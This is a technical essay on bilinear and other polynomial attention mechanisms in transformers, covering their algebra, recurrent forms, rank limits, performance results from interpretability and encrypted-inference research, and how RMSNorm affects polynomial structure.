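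Bilinear attention has two sets of queries and keys and multiplies their scores. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use it in their polynomial transformers. With QK circuits M₁ and M₂, a head computes

yᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢᵀ M₁ xⱼ)(xᵢᵀ M₂ xⱼ) W_OV xⱼ

The head's output is a degree-five polynomial in the input, because the input appears once in each of the two queries, the two keys and the value. Each coefficient is the product of one entry each from M₁, M₂ and W_OV, so these three matrices describe the head completely, including where it attends.

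As with bilinear layers, different weights can give the same function. Doubling M₁ and halving M₂ preserves both the function and its coefficients, as does flipping the signs of both matrices, because the coefficients are products of entries of M₁ and M₂. Exchanging M₁ and M₂ also preserves the function but reorders the coefficients, and symmetrizing the coefficients removes this difference.

If the first set of scores is 3, 1 and 0 and the second is 2, −1 and 4, the weights are the products 6, −1 and 0. The third position gets zero weight because its first score is zero, even though its second score is the highest. A head can use this to attend to tokens with two properties, such as being a noun and being close by.

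The second position has a negative weight, so the head subtracts its value vector. Softmax never does this, and neither does squared attention, which is the special case M₁ = M₂. Negative weights make the QK circuit harder to read on its own. If the OV circuit lowers a token's logit, a negative attention weight raises it, so a researcher has to check the signs of both circuits. Two negative scores also multiply to a positive weight, so scores of −3 and −2 give the same weight of 6 as scores of 3 and 2.

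Bilinear attention normally doesn't divide by the sum of the weights, because the weights can cancel each other out. One advantage is that a head adds nothing to the residual stream when all its scores are zero, while softmax would give each of the three positions a weight of a third. But nothing limits the size of the output. Doubling every input vector multiplies the output by 32, and the sum can keep growing as the text gets longer. Even so, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe bilinear transformers as comparable in performance to standard ones.

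### Rewriting bilinear attention as a recurrence

Bilinear attention can also run with a fixed amount of memory. The product of two dot products is a single dot product between longer vectors:

(q₁·k₁)(q₂·k₂) = Σₐ Σ_b (q₁ₐ k₁ₐ)(q₂_b k₂_b) = Σₐ Σ_b (q₁ₐ q₂_b)(k₁ₐ k₂_b)

The last expression equals (q₁ ⊗ q₂)·(k₁ ⊗ k₂), where q₁ ⊗ q₂ is the vector of all products of an entry of q₁ with an entry of q₂, and k₁ ⊗ k₂ is defined the same way. For example, let q₁ = (1, 2), k₁ = (3, 1), q₂ = (2, −1) and k₂ = (1, 1). The dot products q₁·k₁ and q₂·k₂ are 5 and 1, so their product is 5. The longer vectors q₁ ⊗ q₂ and k₁ ⊗ k₂ are (2, −1, 4, −2) and (3, 3, 1, 1), and their dot product is also 6 − 3 + 4 − 2 = 5.

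For a whole sequence, stack the queries and keys as rows of the matrices Q₁, K₁, Q₂ and K₂. The row-wise Khatri-Rao product, written ⊛, applies ⊗ to matching rows of two matrices. The identity becomes

(Q₁K₁ᵀ) ⊙ (Q₂K₂ᵀ) = (Q₁ ⊛ Q₂)(K₁ ⊛ K₂)ᵀ

The left side is the attention pattern before masking. The right side has the form of linear attention with queries and keys of length d², so the same reordering works. Write q̃ᵢ and k̃ᵢ for the rows of Q₁ ⊛ Q₂ and K₁ ⊛ K₂. The head keeps a d² × d matrix S, which starts at zero, and at each token it computes

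Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + k̃ᵢvᵢᵀ, then yᵢ = Sᵢᵀq̃ᵢ

These outputs exactly match those of the original formula. The causal mask still holds because Sᵢ contains only tokens up to position i. Only the order of the calculation has changed, not the polynomial or its coefficients.

Computing the pattern directly takes about n²·d operations for n tokens, since each pair of positions needs dot products of length d. The recurrence takes about n·d³, because each token updates and reads d³ numbers. The recurrence therefore needs fewer operations when n exceeds d², which is 16,384 tokens for a head dimension of 128. One published figure of 1,600 for this head size is an error. The threshold for memory is lower. The direct method stores two keys and a value for each token, or 3d numbers, while the recurrence stores d³ numbers in total, so the recurrence uses less memory beyond n = d²/3, or about 5,500 tokens.

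These counts ignore constant factors and hardware. *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* points out that building the long vectors explicitly prevents using fused attention algorithms, one of the main reasons standard attention runs fast. In the language model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, each head has dimension 32, so the crossover would be at 1,024 tokens. The context is 512 tokens, so the direct method needs fewer operations at every length up to that limit.

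Squaring one attention score takes about half as much memory as multiplying two different scores, because the products qₐq_b and q_bqₐ are equal when both queries are the same vector. This leaves d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries instead of d². For a head dimension of 64, *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* gives a state about 32 times as large as that of linear attention. Higher powers make attention more selective, but the state becomes about 700 times as large for third powers and 12,000 times as large for fourth powers.

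Qin and colleagues reduce memory use by learning a smaller set of products. For second powers, they map each query q to (Θ₁ᵀq) ⊙ (Θ₂ᵀq), where Θ₁ and Θ₂ are learned matrices with m columns, and treat the keys the same way. This map is a bilinear layer without its output matrix. The head is still a polynomial of degree 5, but its memory now grows with the chosen m rather than d².

### The limit on the rank of the pattern

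The Khatri-Rao identity also limits the patterns that a head can produce. Before masking, the bilinear pattern is the product of an n × d² matrix and a d² × n matrix, so its rank is at most d². The bound is d for linear attention and d(d + 1)/2 for squared attention. Softmax applies the exponential to each score separately, which can raise the rank to n. Even in a two-dimensional head, softmax can concentrate each query's attention on a different position if the queries and keys have large norms and are spread around a circle.

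The d² bound on rank doesn't apply to the causally masked pattern as a whole. The masked pattern is triangular, so it has full rank n whenever its diagonal has no zeros. For example, a pattern with a 1 in every entry has rank 1, but masking turns the entries above the diagonal into zeros and raises the rank to n.

The block of the pattern with queries from the second half of a text and keys from the first half still has rank at most d², because the mask doesn't change it. The recurrence explains this limit, since the head can use information from the first half only through the matrix S.

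Suppose a text lists 2,000 items and later asks for each of them once. For a single head to recall them perfectly, a block of its attention matrix would need one 1 in every row and column, which gives it rank 2,000. A bilinear head of dimension 32 can reach a rank of only 1,024. Qin and colleagues use the standard result that the smallest possible squared error for a given rank is the sum of the squares of the singular values left out. Here all 2,000 singular values equal 1, so the squared error is at least 976. A model can split the recall across several heads or layers, so this limit applies to one head, not the whole transformer.

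### Softmax as an infinite sum of polynomial attentions

Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, show how these polynomial versions relate to softmax. They expand the exponential in its Taylor series, which turns the numerator of softmax attention into

Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)vⱼ = Σⱼ vⱼ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼvⱼ + ½ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ²vⱼ + ⅙ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ³vⱼ + …

The first term sums the values regardless of the scores. The second is linear attention, and the third is squared attention with a factor of ½. The term of power p has degree 2p + 1 and can run as a recurrence with a state of size dᵖ × d, so softmax attention is an infinite sum of such recurrences divided by a common denominator.

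Keeping only the first few terms gives a polynomial numerator. The table compares the exponential with the square and with three truncated series.

| Score s | eˢ | s² | Series up to s² | Series up to s³ | Series up to s¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 100 | 41 | −126 | 1,343 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 9 | 2.5 | −2 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 9 | 8.5 | 13 | 20.1 |
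| 10 | 22,026 | 100 | 61 | 228 | 12,842 |

Truncation works well only for scores near zero. At high scores, the truncated series grows too slowly and loses selectivity. At very negative scores, a series that ends in an odd power gives negative weights. One that ends in an even power stays positive but rises again as scores fall, so a score of −10 gets a large weight where softmax gives almost none. After truncation, adding a constant to all scores also changes the result, because e^(s+c) = eˢeᶜ holds only for the full series.

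How much this matters depends on the scores that trained models produce. *The Hedgehog & the Porcupine* (2024) tested the series up to s² in the older language model BERT. The scores stayed in the range where a higher score always gives a higher weight, and performance nearly matched softmax. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) used the same series in the Based family of language models. According to Qin and colleagues, these models first compress the queries and keys to a lower dimension, and also have a separate attention mechanism for nearby tokens.

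Mongaras and Larson trained language models of about 300 million parameters with increasing numbers of terms. The loss moved smoothly from the level of linear attention to that of softmax, and with powers up to 10 the difference from softmax was negligible. The numerator then has degree 21. With their head dimension of 64, the recurrence for the tenth power alone would need about 10¹⁸ products per key, so the recurrence is useful as a description but not as an algorithm. Computing the scores first and then raising them to the tenth power is easy.

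Heinsen and Kozachkov (2026), in *Self-Attention at Constant Cost per Token via Symmetry-Aware Taylor Approximation*, shrink the recurrent state by storing each distinct product once. For a head dimension of 64 and powers up to 3, the state has about 3.1 million numbers. A softmax head stores more than that after roughly 24,000 tokens. They report that this series reproduces softmax attention with errors of about 0.001, close to the resolution of 16-bit numbers.

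That result is weaker than it sounds because Heinsen and Kozachkov tested random queries, keys and values rather than a trained model. Their scores had a standard deviation of about 1, so they rarely went above 3. Averaging many random values also gives outputs near zero, with a typical entry of about 0.005 after 100,000 tokens, so a small absolute error is easy to achieve.

A truncated series does not make the head polynomial if the denominator remains. Heinsen and Kozachkov truncate the denominator too, which gives a ratio of two polynomials. Mongaras and Larson tested whether the denominator is necessary by keeping the full exponential and changing only the division:

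- Dividing the output vector by its own length gave the same loss as softmax. This held for models of about 2 billion parameters and for contexts of 4,096 tokens.
- Replacing the denominator with a learned gate gave a slightly higher loss and some instability.
- Dividing by the number of tokens gave a similar loss to softmax, but training was unstable.

The weights therefore don't have to add up to 1. But dividing by the vector's length preserves much of the denominator's effect. It cancels any constant added to the scores, and the output points in the same direction as with softmax. However, the length involves a square root, so the result isn't polynomial. Dividing by the number of tokens instead would avoid this problem, because that number depends only on the position. Together with a truncated series, this would make the whole head a polynomial, at the risk of the instability that Mongaras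 and Larson observed.

### Masks, positions and query-key normalization

Practical attention layers have other parts besides the scores and values, and most of them keep the layer polynomial. The causal mask multiplies some weights by 0 and the rest by 1. Dividing the scores by a fixed number, such as √d, only rescales the coefficients. Biases in the queries and keys add terms of lower degree.

Rotary position embeddings, the usual way to encode the distance between two tokens, also keep attention polynomial. They rotate pairs of entries in each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. If Rᵢ is the rotation at position i, the score becomes (Rᵢqᵢ)·(Rⱼkⱼ) = qᵢᵀRⱼ₋ᵢkⱼ. The rotation Rⱼ₋ᵢ depends on the distance between the tokens but not on their content, so it is a constant matrix for any two positions and the degree doesn't change. However, each distance has its own QK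 circuit, W_QᵀRⱼ₋ᵢW_K, so a researcher has more to read. A context of 512 tokens has 512 of these circuits, all computed from the same weights. *Conformal Transformations for Symmetric Power Transformers* shows that rotary embeddings also work with the recurrent form of power attention.

Normalizing the queries and keys does break the polynomial. Some transformers divide each query and key by its length, or apply RMSNorm to it, so that the scores can't become too large. For bilinear attention, dividing by the length gives

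yᵢ = 1/(‖q₁ᵢ‖‖q₂ᵢ‖) · Σⱼ (q₁ᵢ·k₁ⱼ)(q₂ᵢ·k₂ⱼ) / (‖k₁ⱼ‖‖k₂ⱼ‖) · vⱼ

Each length is the square root of a quadratic polynomial in the residual stream. The query lengths are the same for every term and can move outside the sum, but each key has its own lengths, which change the relative weights of the positions. Squared attention removes the square roots because both scores are divided by the same two lengths, but the division remains, so the result is a ratio of polynomials.

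This normalization makes the head much more stable. Doubling every input vector leaves the scores unchanged and only doubles the output, whereas without normalization it multiplies the output by 32. But bounded scores also reduce the benefit of higher powers. Mongaras and Larson found that adding Taylor terms didn't help a version of linear attention based on the cosine between query and key, and they suggest this is because powers of numbers below 1 are small.

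Query-key normalization preserves the recurrence and the rank limit, since both require only that each query and each key be a vector computed at its own position. A design can therefore be linear attention, with all its efficiency on long texts, without being polynomial. The language model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues does not normalize queries or keys, though it does have rotary embeddings, biases in the queries and keys, and a fixed attention scale of 0.35.

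To analyze a model with this normalization, a researcher can hold the lengths constant. A bilinear head has four lengths per token, so a layer with 8 heads and 512 tokens requires recording 16,384 numbers. Freezing the complete attention patterns would require about a million. With only the lengths held constant, the head is again a polynomial of degree 5, and its attention pattern can still change with the input.

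## What polynomial attention costs in performance

Bilinear attention makes a transformer easier to analyze, but few people would train such a model if it performed much worse than a standard one. The most direct evidence is an experiment Logan Riggs published in January 2026, in which bilinear attention needed a few percent more training data to match standard attention. Cryptographers have also built polynomial transformers, for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Both lines of work mostly measure average loss, which is a poor measure of recall, the ability to retrieve something from earlier in the text.

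### Four language models with 500 million parameters

Riggs trained four models, one for each combination of feed-forward layer (SwiGLU or bilinear) and attention (softmax or bilinear). Each had about 500 million parameters and was trained on FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web text. Riggs compared how many batches of data the models needed to reach a loss of 3.0, at which a model's average uncertainty is about that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

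Switching from SwiGLU to bilinear layers barely affected performance, while switching to bilinear attention reduced it slightly. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches than the standard one, but with only one model per combination, it is unclear how much this figure would vary between training runs.

The comparison also favors bilinear attention because its second set of queries and keys gave the models about 10% more parameters. If compute per batch grows in proportion to the parameters, 4% more batches amount to about 14% more compute. For a fairer baseline, Riggs tried differential attention, a softmax variant that also has two sets of queries and keys. It did about 100% worse, and Riggs suspected poor settings or a bug.

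Softmax attention also ran much faster per step, because it used an optimized GPU routine that bilinear attention lacked. Riggs assumed equal time per step, reasoning that bilinear attention could have its own optimized routine and needs fewer operations on very long texts.

Earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small, about 124 million parameters, gave much worse results for the bilinear variants. This could mean that bilinear attention catches up as models grow. Riggs thinks it more likely that the training code, which other people had tuned for softmax attention at exactly that size, put the variants at a disadvantage. Results from two sizes are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Overall, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax.

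None of the four models is strictly polynomial. Riggs kept RMSNorm on the residual stream and normalized the queries and keys, which Riggs acknowledges breaks the polynomial form. The experiment shows that a model can perform nearly as well without softmax if it keeps normalization. It doesn't measure how well a transformer performs when it is polynomial from the tokens to the logits.

### Denser attention patterns

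Riggs later wrote that bilinear attention produces denser patterns than softmax, with weight spread over more positions, and that this suits games such as chess and Othello better. Riggs gives no data for either claim, though the second is plausible because many squares of a board can matter at once.

Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2024) provide some indirect evidence for the first claim in *PowerSoftmax*. They trained 12-layer language models whose attention weights are even powers of the scores, divided by the sum of those powers. Averaged over 1,000 texts, fourth powers spread attention more evenly than twelfth powers, which concentrated it on nearby tokens. Bilinear attention multiplies only two scores, so it might spread attention even more evenly.

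*Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that points the same way. It considers a text in which a few positions outscore all the others by an amount that grows with the square root of the text's length. In this case, squaring is the threshold at which attention can concentrate on a few tokens however long the text is. In the earlier example with 10,000 competing positions, a score of 100 gets half the total weight with squared scores, 1% with unsquared scores, and 99.99% with fourth powers.

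Both results concern positive attention weights that add up to 1. A bilinear head's weights have neither property, and the head gives a token zero weight if either of the token's two scores is zero. Its attention patterns could therefore be sparse if training favored that.

### Transformers for encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption allows a server to compute on a user's data without decrypting it. Most work on running transformers this way uses the CKKS scheme, which can only add and multiply encrypted numbers, so every operation in the transformer has to be a polynomial. Although the aim is privacy, this work also shows how that restriction affects performance.

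Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues (2023) built the first polynomial transformer in *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption*. They replaced softmax with a function applied to each attention score separately, and divided the result by the square root of the text's length. Like bilinear attention, this has no denominator that depends on the scores. They first tried polynomial functions, including the square, but training was unstable. They then trained with standard activation functions, added a training phase that penalized large inputs to the non-polynomial steps, and finally replaced those steps with polynomials that approximate them well over the smaller range.

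Bilinear attention may have the same instability, since squared scores are a special case of it. Riggs's models didn't have this problem, perhaps because normalizing the queries and keys kept the scores bounded. But this normalization isn't always necessary, since Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained their language model without normalizing queries or keys.

*PowerSoftmax* keeps the denominator and replaces only the exponential with a power. This is easier to train, but the division then needs its own polynomial approximation. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) approximated the softmax, RMSNorm and activation functions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 without retraining it.

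The table gives the perplexities from these three projects. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better. The rows use different texts and tokenizers, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model | Replacement for softmax | Original | New attention only | Fully polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53M parameters, WikiText-103 | Function of each score | 18.98 | 19.07 | 19.89 |
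| 96M parameters, WikiText-103 | Function of each score | 16.89 | 16.98 | 18.91 |
| 16 layers, WikiText-103 | Powers with denominator | 17.64 | 17.81 | not reported |
| Language model, the Pile | Powers with denominator | 16.05 | 16.51 | not reported |
| Llama 3 8B, WikiText-2 | Approximate softmax | 12.67 | not reported | 12.79 |

In the 2023 models, replacing softmax raised perplexity by only about 0.5%. Most of the loss in quality came from the last step, which replaced LayerNorm and the activation functions, including the one in attention, with polynomials. This step reduced quality much more in the 12-layer model than in the 6-layer one. It came after training, so training could not correct for the errors. A model that is polynomial throughout training would not have this problem, although it might be unstable.

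The result for Llama 3 looks very good, but it comes from eight passages totaling 1,016 predicted tokens. Fan and colleagues measured it on unencrypted text, and they left the encrypted model's perplexity blank in their draft.

### A polynomial model with 1.4 billion parameters

The largest model in *PowerSoftmax* is a converted version of Pythia, an open language model with 1.4 billion parameters. Zimerman, Adir and colleagues replaced its softmax with fourth powers and trained it for another 100 steps. They then trained it for about 17,000 more steps to shrink the inputs to the remaining non-polynomial functions, before replacing those functions too.

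Without examples in the prompt, the average score on eight benchmarks fell from 53.9% to 52.9%. With five examples, accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, dropped from 57% to 49%, while most other scores changed little. The original scores come from the Pythia paper, so the baseline had none of the additional training. That training probably affected the comparison, because a converted 70-million-parameter model beat its original on several tests, scoring 26% on LAMBADA against the original's 19%. A softmax model with the same additional training would have been a better baseline. The encrypted test used only the 70-million-parameter model, which took 93 seconds for each text of 128 tokens.

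Two other findings in *PowerSoftmax* bear more closely on bilinear attention, and both are somewhat unfavorable:

- Powers between 4 and 8 worked best, and squared scores did worse. Bilinear attention also multiplies two scores, though it can choose them independently.
- In a comparison of 12-layer models trained from scratch, softmax reached a perplexity of 8.48 and PowerSoftmax 8.69. The 2023 method, which has no denominator, reached only 9.12. Zimerman and colleagues also failed to train 32-layer models with that method, and they suspect the missing denominator.

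*PolySketchFormer* (2023) also reports performance comparable to softmax for even exponents of 4 or more. As *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) explains, that design divides by 1 plus the sum of the attention scores raised to that exponent, so it is not polynomial either.

In *Rethinking Attention*, however, Saratchandran, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue that softmax works well because it limits the size of the attention matrix, not because its weights form a probability distribution. The softmax weights in each row are positive and sum to 1, so their squares sum to at most 1. The Frobenius norm of an n × n attention matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is therefore at most √n. They report strong performance for polynomials that control this norm in other ways, even with negative weights and rows that don't sum to 1. If they are right,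 bilinear attention can do without a denominator as long as something else, such as a fixed scale, keeps the norm from growing too large.

### Dividing with a polynomial

No polynomial equals 1/x, but one can come close over a limited range. *PowerSoftmax* uses Goldschmidt's algorithm, which is easiest to understand as a product. With e = 1 − x,

1/x = (1 + e)(1 + e²)(1 + e⁴)(1 + e⁸) …

This holds for x between 0 and 2, and each new factor takes one more squaring. For x = 0.5, the first three factors give 1.992, where the correct answer is 2. Small values of x need many more factors. For x = 0.001, it takes 13 to get within 0.1%. The method fails outside the range. For x = 3, the first three factors give −85 instead of 0.33.

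Zimerman and colleagues therefore work to keep the denominator within a narrow range. They add a small constant to keep it away from zero and penalize large scores during training. They also use the mean of the powers instead of the sum, so that the denominator doesn't grow with the length of the text. The server has the length, so it can correct for using the mean exactly. They then compute each division with 21 iterations, and the product of the 21 resulting factors is a polynomial of degree 2²¹ − 1, or about two million.

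Fan and colleagues approximate softmax itself, using the fact that doubling all scores squares the weights before normalization:

softmax(2s)ⱼ = softmax(s)ⱼ² / Σₖ softmax(s)ₖ²

They shrink the scores until a low-degree polynomial can approximate the exponential, then square and renormalize repeatedly to undo the shrinking. For example, halving scores of 2 and 0 gives 1 and 0, whose softmax weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Squaring and renormalizing these gives 0.88 and 0.12, the correct weights for the original scores. Most layers of Llama 3 need two rounds, and the last layer needs five. Each round requires another polynomial for the normalization. They set the range for most of these polynomials by recording the smallest and largest inputs on sample text and applying a safety factor of 1.2.

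*CGF-Softmax* (2026) reformulates softmax to avoid the division altogether, and reports accuracy close to the exact version on image models and one language model.

These methods are of limited use for weight-based analysis. The server only has to evaluate the polynomials, so a degree in the millions is acceptable if it can be reached by repeated squaring. Such a polynomial is of very little use to a researcher who wants to read its coefficients. The approximation also holds only for inputs similar to the sample text, and a backdoor trigger could easily fall outside that range. Bilinear attention has degree 5 per layer and is exact for every input. The encryption results therefore show that polynomial models can perform well at scale, but they don't show that low-degree models can.

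### Recall

The average loss can hide a large weakness in recall. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) compared softmax with four modern versions of linear attention in models of about 340 million parameters. It measured loss separately on tokens that complete a rare pair seen earlier in the same text, which a model can predict by recalling the earlier occurrence. These made up only 1.7% of all tokens. The linear models had a loss 0.12 to 0.22 higher than softmax on these tokens, and nearly the same loss on the rest. Even the largest gap adds less than 0.004 to the average loss, so it would be hard to see in a comparison like Riggs's.

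The gap grew with distance. When a rare token had first appeared at least 512 tokens earlier, after the same preceding token, the linear models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 higher than the softmax model's. An induction head is useful in this situation. In another test, the models read a 2,048-token passage followed by an exact copy. The softmax model predicted 95% of the copied tokens correctly. DeltaNet, one of the linear models, predicted 56% correctly, but it could predict about half without having seen the passage before.

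Lack of memory was not the main cause of the weakness. After additional training on copying, DeltaNet reproduced passages of 4,096 tokens with 99.8% accuracy, but its ordinary predictions became much worse. A milder change repeated some sentences in the training text and gave more weight to tokens that depend on distant context. This closed the gap on distant rare pairs and harmed general performance less. Ordinary training apparently provides too weak a signal for linear models to learn recall, although softmax models learn it anyway.

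These results don't carry over directly to bilinear attention, which none of the four models used. The models add mechanisms for erasing old information, which bilinear attention lacks, and have much less memory for the same head dimension. In tests on artificial data, Lindqvist and Orvieto found that linear attention could recall roughly one association for every 32 numbers in its state. A linear attention head of dimension 32 has a state of 1,024 numbers, enough for about 32 associations. A bilinear head of the same dimension has a state of 32,768 numbers. If the same ratio held, it could recall about 1,000 associations, more than enough for a context of 512 tokens. However, nobody has tested the ratio for bilinear heads, and a model with enough memory may not learn to use it.

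Experiments with power attention, the closest relative tested on long texts, support the idea that memory size matters. In *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention*, linear and softmax attention performed equally well with 32 tokens of context, when their states were the same size. Softmax did better as the context grew, and at 8,192 tokens its state was 256 times larger. Power attention, which has a larger state than linear attention, achieved a lower loss than either for the same compute when trained on texts of 65,536 tokens. But the version tested divides by the sum of the attention weights, and the experiments measured only loss.

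Another option is to keep softmax in a few layers. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained 72 models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and different ratios of linear to softmax layers. General language performance hardly depended on the ratio. At 340 million parameters, a purely linear model averaged 44.2% on six benchmarks, against 44.4% for a standard transformer. Recall improved substantially with more softmax layers, and Wang and colleagues recommend one softmax layer for every three to six linear layers. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) likewise describes long-range recall as depending mostly on a small set of softmax layers. A hybrid with bilinear attention in the other layers would leave fewer attention patterns to freeze, but those patterns would probably matter most for recall.

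## What normalization does to a polynomial model

A transformer with bilinear layers and bilinear attention is not a polynomial if it normalizes its residual stream, because the weights cannot absorb the division by the normalization scale. In a stack of bilinear layers the scales almost cancel out, but in attention they leave square roots that no later step removes.

### The parts that fold into the weights

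Let s be the normalization scale, P the matrix that subtracts the mean, G the diagonal matrix of gains and b the bias. After LayerNorm, the next layer receives GPx/s + b. If that layer is bilinear and has the symmetric interaction matrix Q along some output direction, its output is

y = xᵀ(PGQGP)x / s² + 2bᵀQGPx / s + bᵀQb

PGQGP is the same size as Q, so a researcher can compute it once and use it instead of Q. The linear and constant coefficients also come directly from the weights.

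Mean subtraction can also move into the layers before the normalization. If every layer reads the residual stream through LayerNorm, adding the same number to all entries of the stream has no effect. One can therefore subtract the mean from each column of the embedding matrix and of every other matrix that writes to the stream, and from any output biases. The residual vectors then have a mean of zero, and for such vectors LayerNorm and RMSNorm are the same function, as *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) notes. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) uses the same idea to speed up models, with an exact replacement for LayerNorm wherever it directly follows a linear layer.

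Models also do well without mean subtraction. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced RMSNorm, reports quality comparable to LayerNorm on several language tasks and speedups of 7% to 64%. Dropping mean subtraction doesn't make exact analysis easier, though, because that step can already be folded into the weights.

### One coordinate changes every product

Suppose a bilinear layer computes the product x₁x₂ from a three-dimensional vector that has passed through RMSNorm. Without the gain and the tiny ε, the result is

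y = 3x₁x₂ / (x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)

The input (3, 4, 0) gives 36/25 = 1.44, and (3, 4, 5) gives 36/50 = 0.72. The interaction matrix has nonzero entries only for the pair x₁ and x₂, yet changing x₃ from 0 to 5 halves the output.

The interaction matrix remains informative in other ways. The scale is positive, so y always has the same sign as x₁x₂. Normalization multiplies all the products that the layer computes at one token by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. RMSNorm also gives every three-dimensional vector a length of √3, so y must lie between three times the smallest eigenvalue and three times the largest, here −1.5 and 1.5. Without normalization, this bound would grow with the length of the input vector.

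Any component can change the scale, which makes circuit analysis difficult. If an attention head in the first layer writes 5 into x₃, it halves this product even if no weight connects the head to the bilinear layer. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that each component affects almost every later one in this way.

Path expansion still splits the numerator into a sum of paths, but all the paths share one denominator, the normalization scale. The squared scale is the mean square of a sum of contributions, so it contains a dot product for every pair of them, including each contribution with itself. A model with 12 blocks and 12 heads per block has 157 contributions at the end: the embedding, 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers. The final squared scale therefore contains 12,403 distinct dot products.

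### Ratios of polynomials and square roots

The squared scale, s² = mean(x²) + ε, is a quadratic polynomial in x. The scale s is its square root, so the algebra is much simpler when s appears in even powers.

A bilinear layer without biases multiplies two normalized copies of its input:

B(x/s, x/s) = B(x, x) / s²

When the input to a bilinear layer is RMS-normalized, the layer's output is a ratio of two quadratic polynomials, with no square root. *Flash normalization* (2024) uses this to save multiplications by dividing the layer's output once by the mean square instead of normalizing its input.

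Biases bring the square root back because they multiply a constant by a normalized vector, which leaves a term divided by s instead of s², like the middle term in the LayerNorm formula above. One way to avoid this is to append the constant 1 to x before the normalization instead of after it, so that every term is divided by s².

Bilinear attention reads five normalized vectors, two queries at position i and two keys and a value at position j. A head computes

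yᵢ = (1/sᵢ²) Σⱼ (xᵢᵀM₁xⱼ)(xᵢᵀM₂xⱼ) W_OV xⱼ / sⱼ³

The queries contribute an even power of sᵢ, and the two keys contribute an even power of sⱼ. The value adds one more factor of sⱼ, so a square root remains. We can't factor it out of the sum because each source position has its own scale.

| What follows RMSNorm (no biases) | Scale in the denominator | Square root left? |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | s | yes |
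| Bilinear layer | s² | no |
| Linear attention | sᵢ sⱼ² | yes, at the destination |
| Bilinear attention | sᵢ² sⱼ³ | yes, at each source |
| Bilinear attention with unnormalized values | sᵢ² sⱼ² | no |

Leaving the values unnormalized would make the head a ratio of polynomials, but its output would grow with the length of the source vectors. Riggs normalized the queries and keys a second time, which makes the algebra worse because it replaces the original scales in the scores with the square roots in the four query and key lengths.

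The inputs to the next attention layer already contain square roots, so the new scales are nested square roots. Treating each 1/s as an extra variable t, with t²(mean(x²) + ε) = 1, avoids writing these out. The model is then exactly a polynomial in the tokens and the extra variables. However, a 12-block model has 25 normalizations per token, so a text of 512 tokens needs 12,800 extra variables, each with its own equation.

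### When a later RMSNorm cancels an earlier scale

If ε is zero, multiplying a vector x by a positive constant c does not change the output of RMSNorm, so RMSNorm(cx) = RMSNorm(x). *Flash normalization* uses this property to skip the first of two normalizations when only a linear layer separates them.

The same cancellation happens across a bilinear layer. Suppose the layer has two outputs, x₁x₂ and x₁². On the input (3, 4, 5), they are 12 and 9 without normalization, or 0.72 and 0.54 if RMSNorm is applied to the input first. A second RMSNorm, applied to the outputs, turns either pair into 1.13 and 0.85, so the first scale has no effect on the next layer's input.

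A residual connection complicates this because it adds x, which no one has divided by anything. But the sum can go over a common denominator:

x + B(x, x)/s² = (s²x + B(x, x)) / s²

The next RMSNorm cancels the factor 1/s², and what remains is a vector of polynomials of degree 3. This can continue through any number of layers. Suppose the residual stream is p/D, where p is a vector of polynomials and D is a single positive polynomial. The next RMSNorm cancels D, and after the next bilinear layer the stream is

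p/D + B(p, p)/s(p)² = (s(p)²p + D·B(p, p)) / (D·s(p)²)

This is again a vector of polynomials divided by one positive polynomial. A stack of bilinear layers with residual connections and RMSNorm, but no biases, is therefore one polynomial followed by a single normalization. After n layers, the polynomial's degree can reach 3ⁿ, compared with 2ⁿ without normalization. For six layers, that is 729 instead of 64.

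A nonzero ε prevents exact cancellation, but it only changes s(p)² to mean(p²) + εD², which is still a polynomial. The conclusion and the degrees stay the same.

The last normalization, before the unembedding, divides all logits by the same positive number, so the polynomial p exactly determines their ranking and the most likely answer. The remaining square root affects only how concentrated the output probabilities are.

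This argument fails for attention because a head adds vectors from positions with different scales. With two source positions, the sum is N₁/s₁³ + N₂/s₂³, where N₁ and N₂ are polynomials. Over a common denominator, the numerator is s₂³N₁ + s₁³N₂, which still contains the square roots s₁ and s₂. Normalization changes the proportions in which the head mixes the two positions, and a later RMSNorm can't restore them. For example, doubling the first source vector multiplies its contribution by 8 in a head without normalization, but leaves it unchanged in a head with RMSNorm.

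### Is RMSNorm a tensor network?

A tensor network represents a large tensor as many small ones, joined by sums over shared indices. When its inputs are copies of x, it computes a polynomial in x. Riggs wrote that polynomial transformers can keep RMSNorm because it is "secretly a tensor network". Riggs gave no derivation but said an explanation from Thomas Dooms, a frequent coauthor, was forthcoming. Dooms does not appear to have published one, so the derivation above is original, apart from the two facts it shares with *Flash normalization*.

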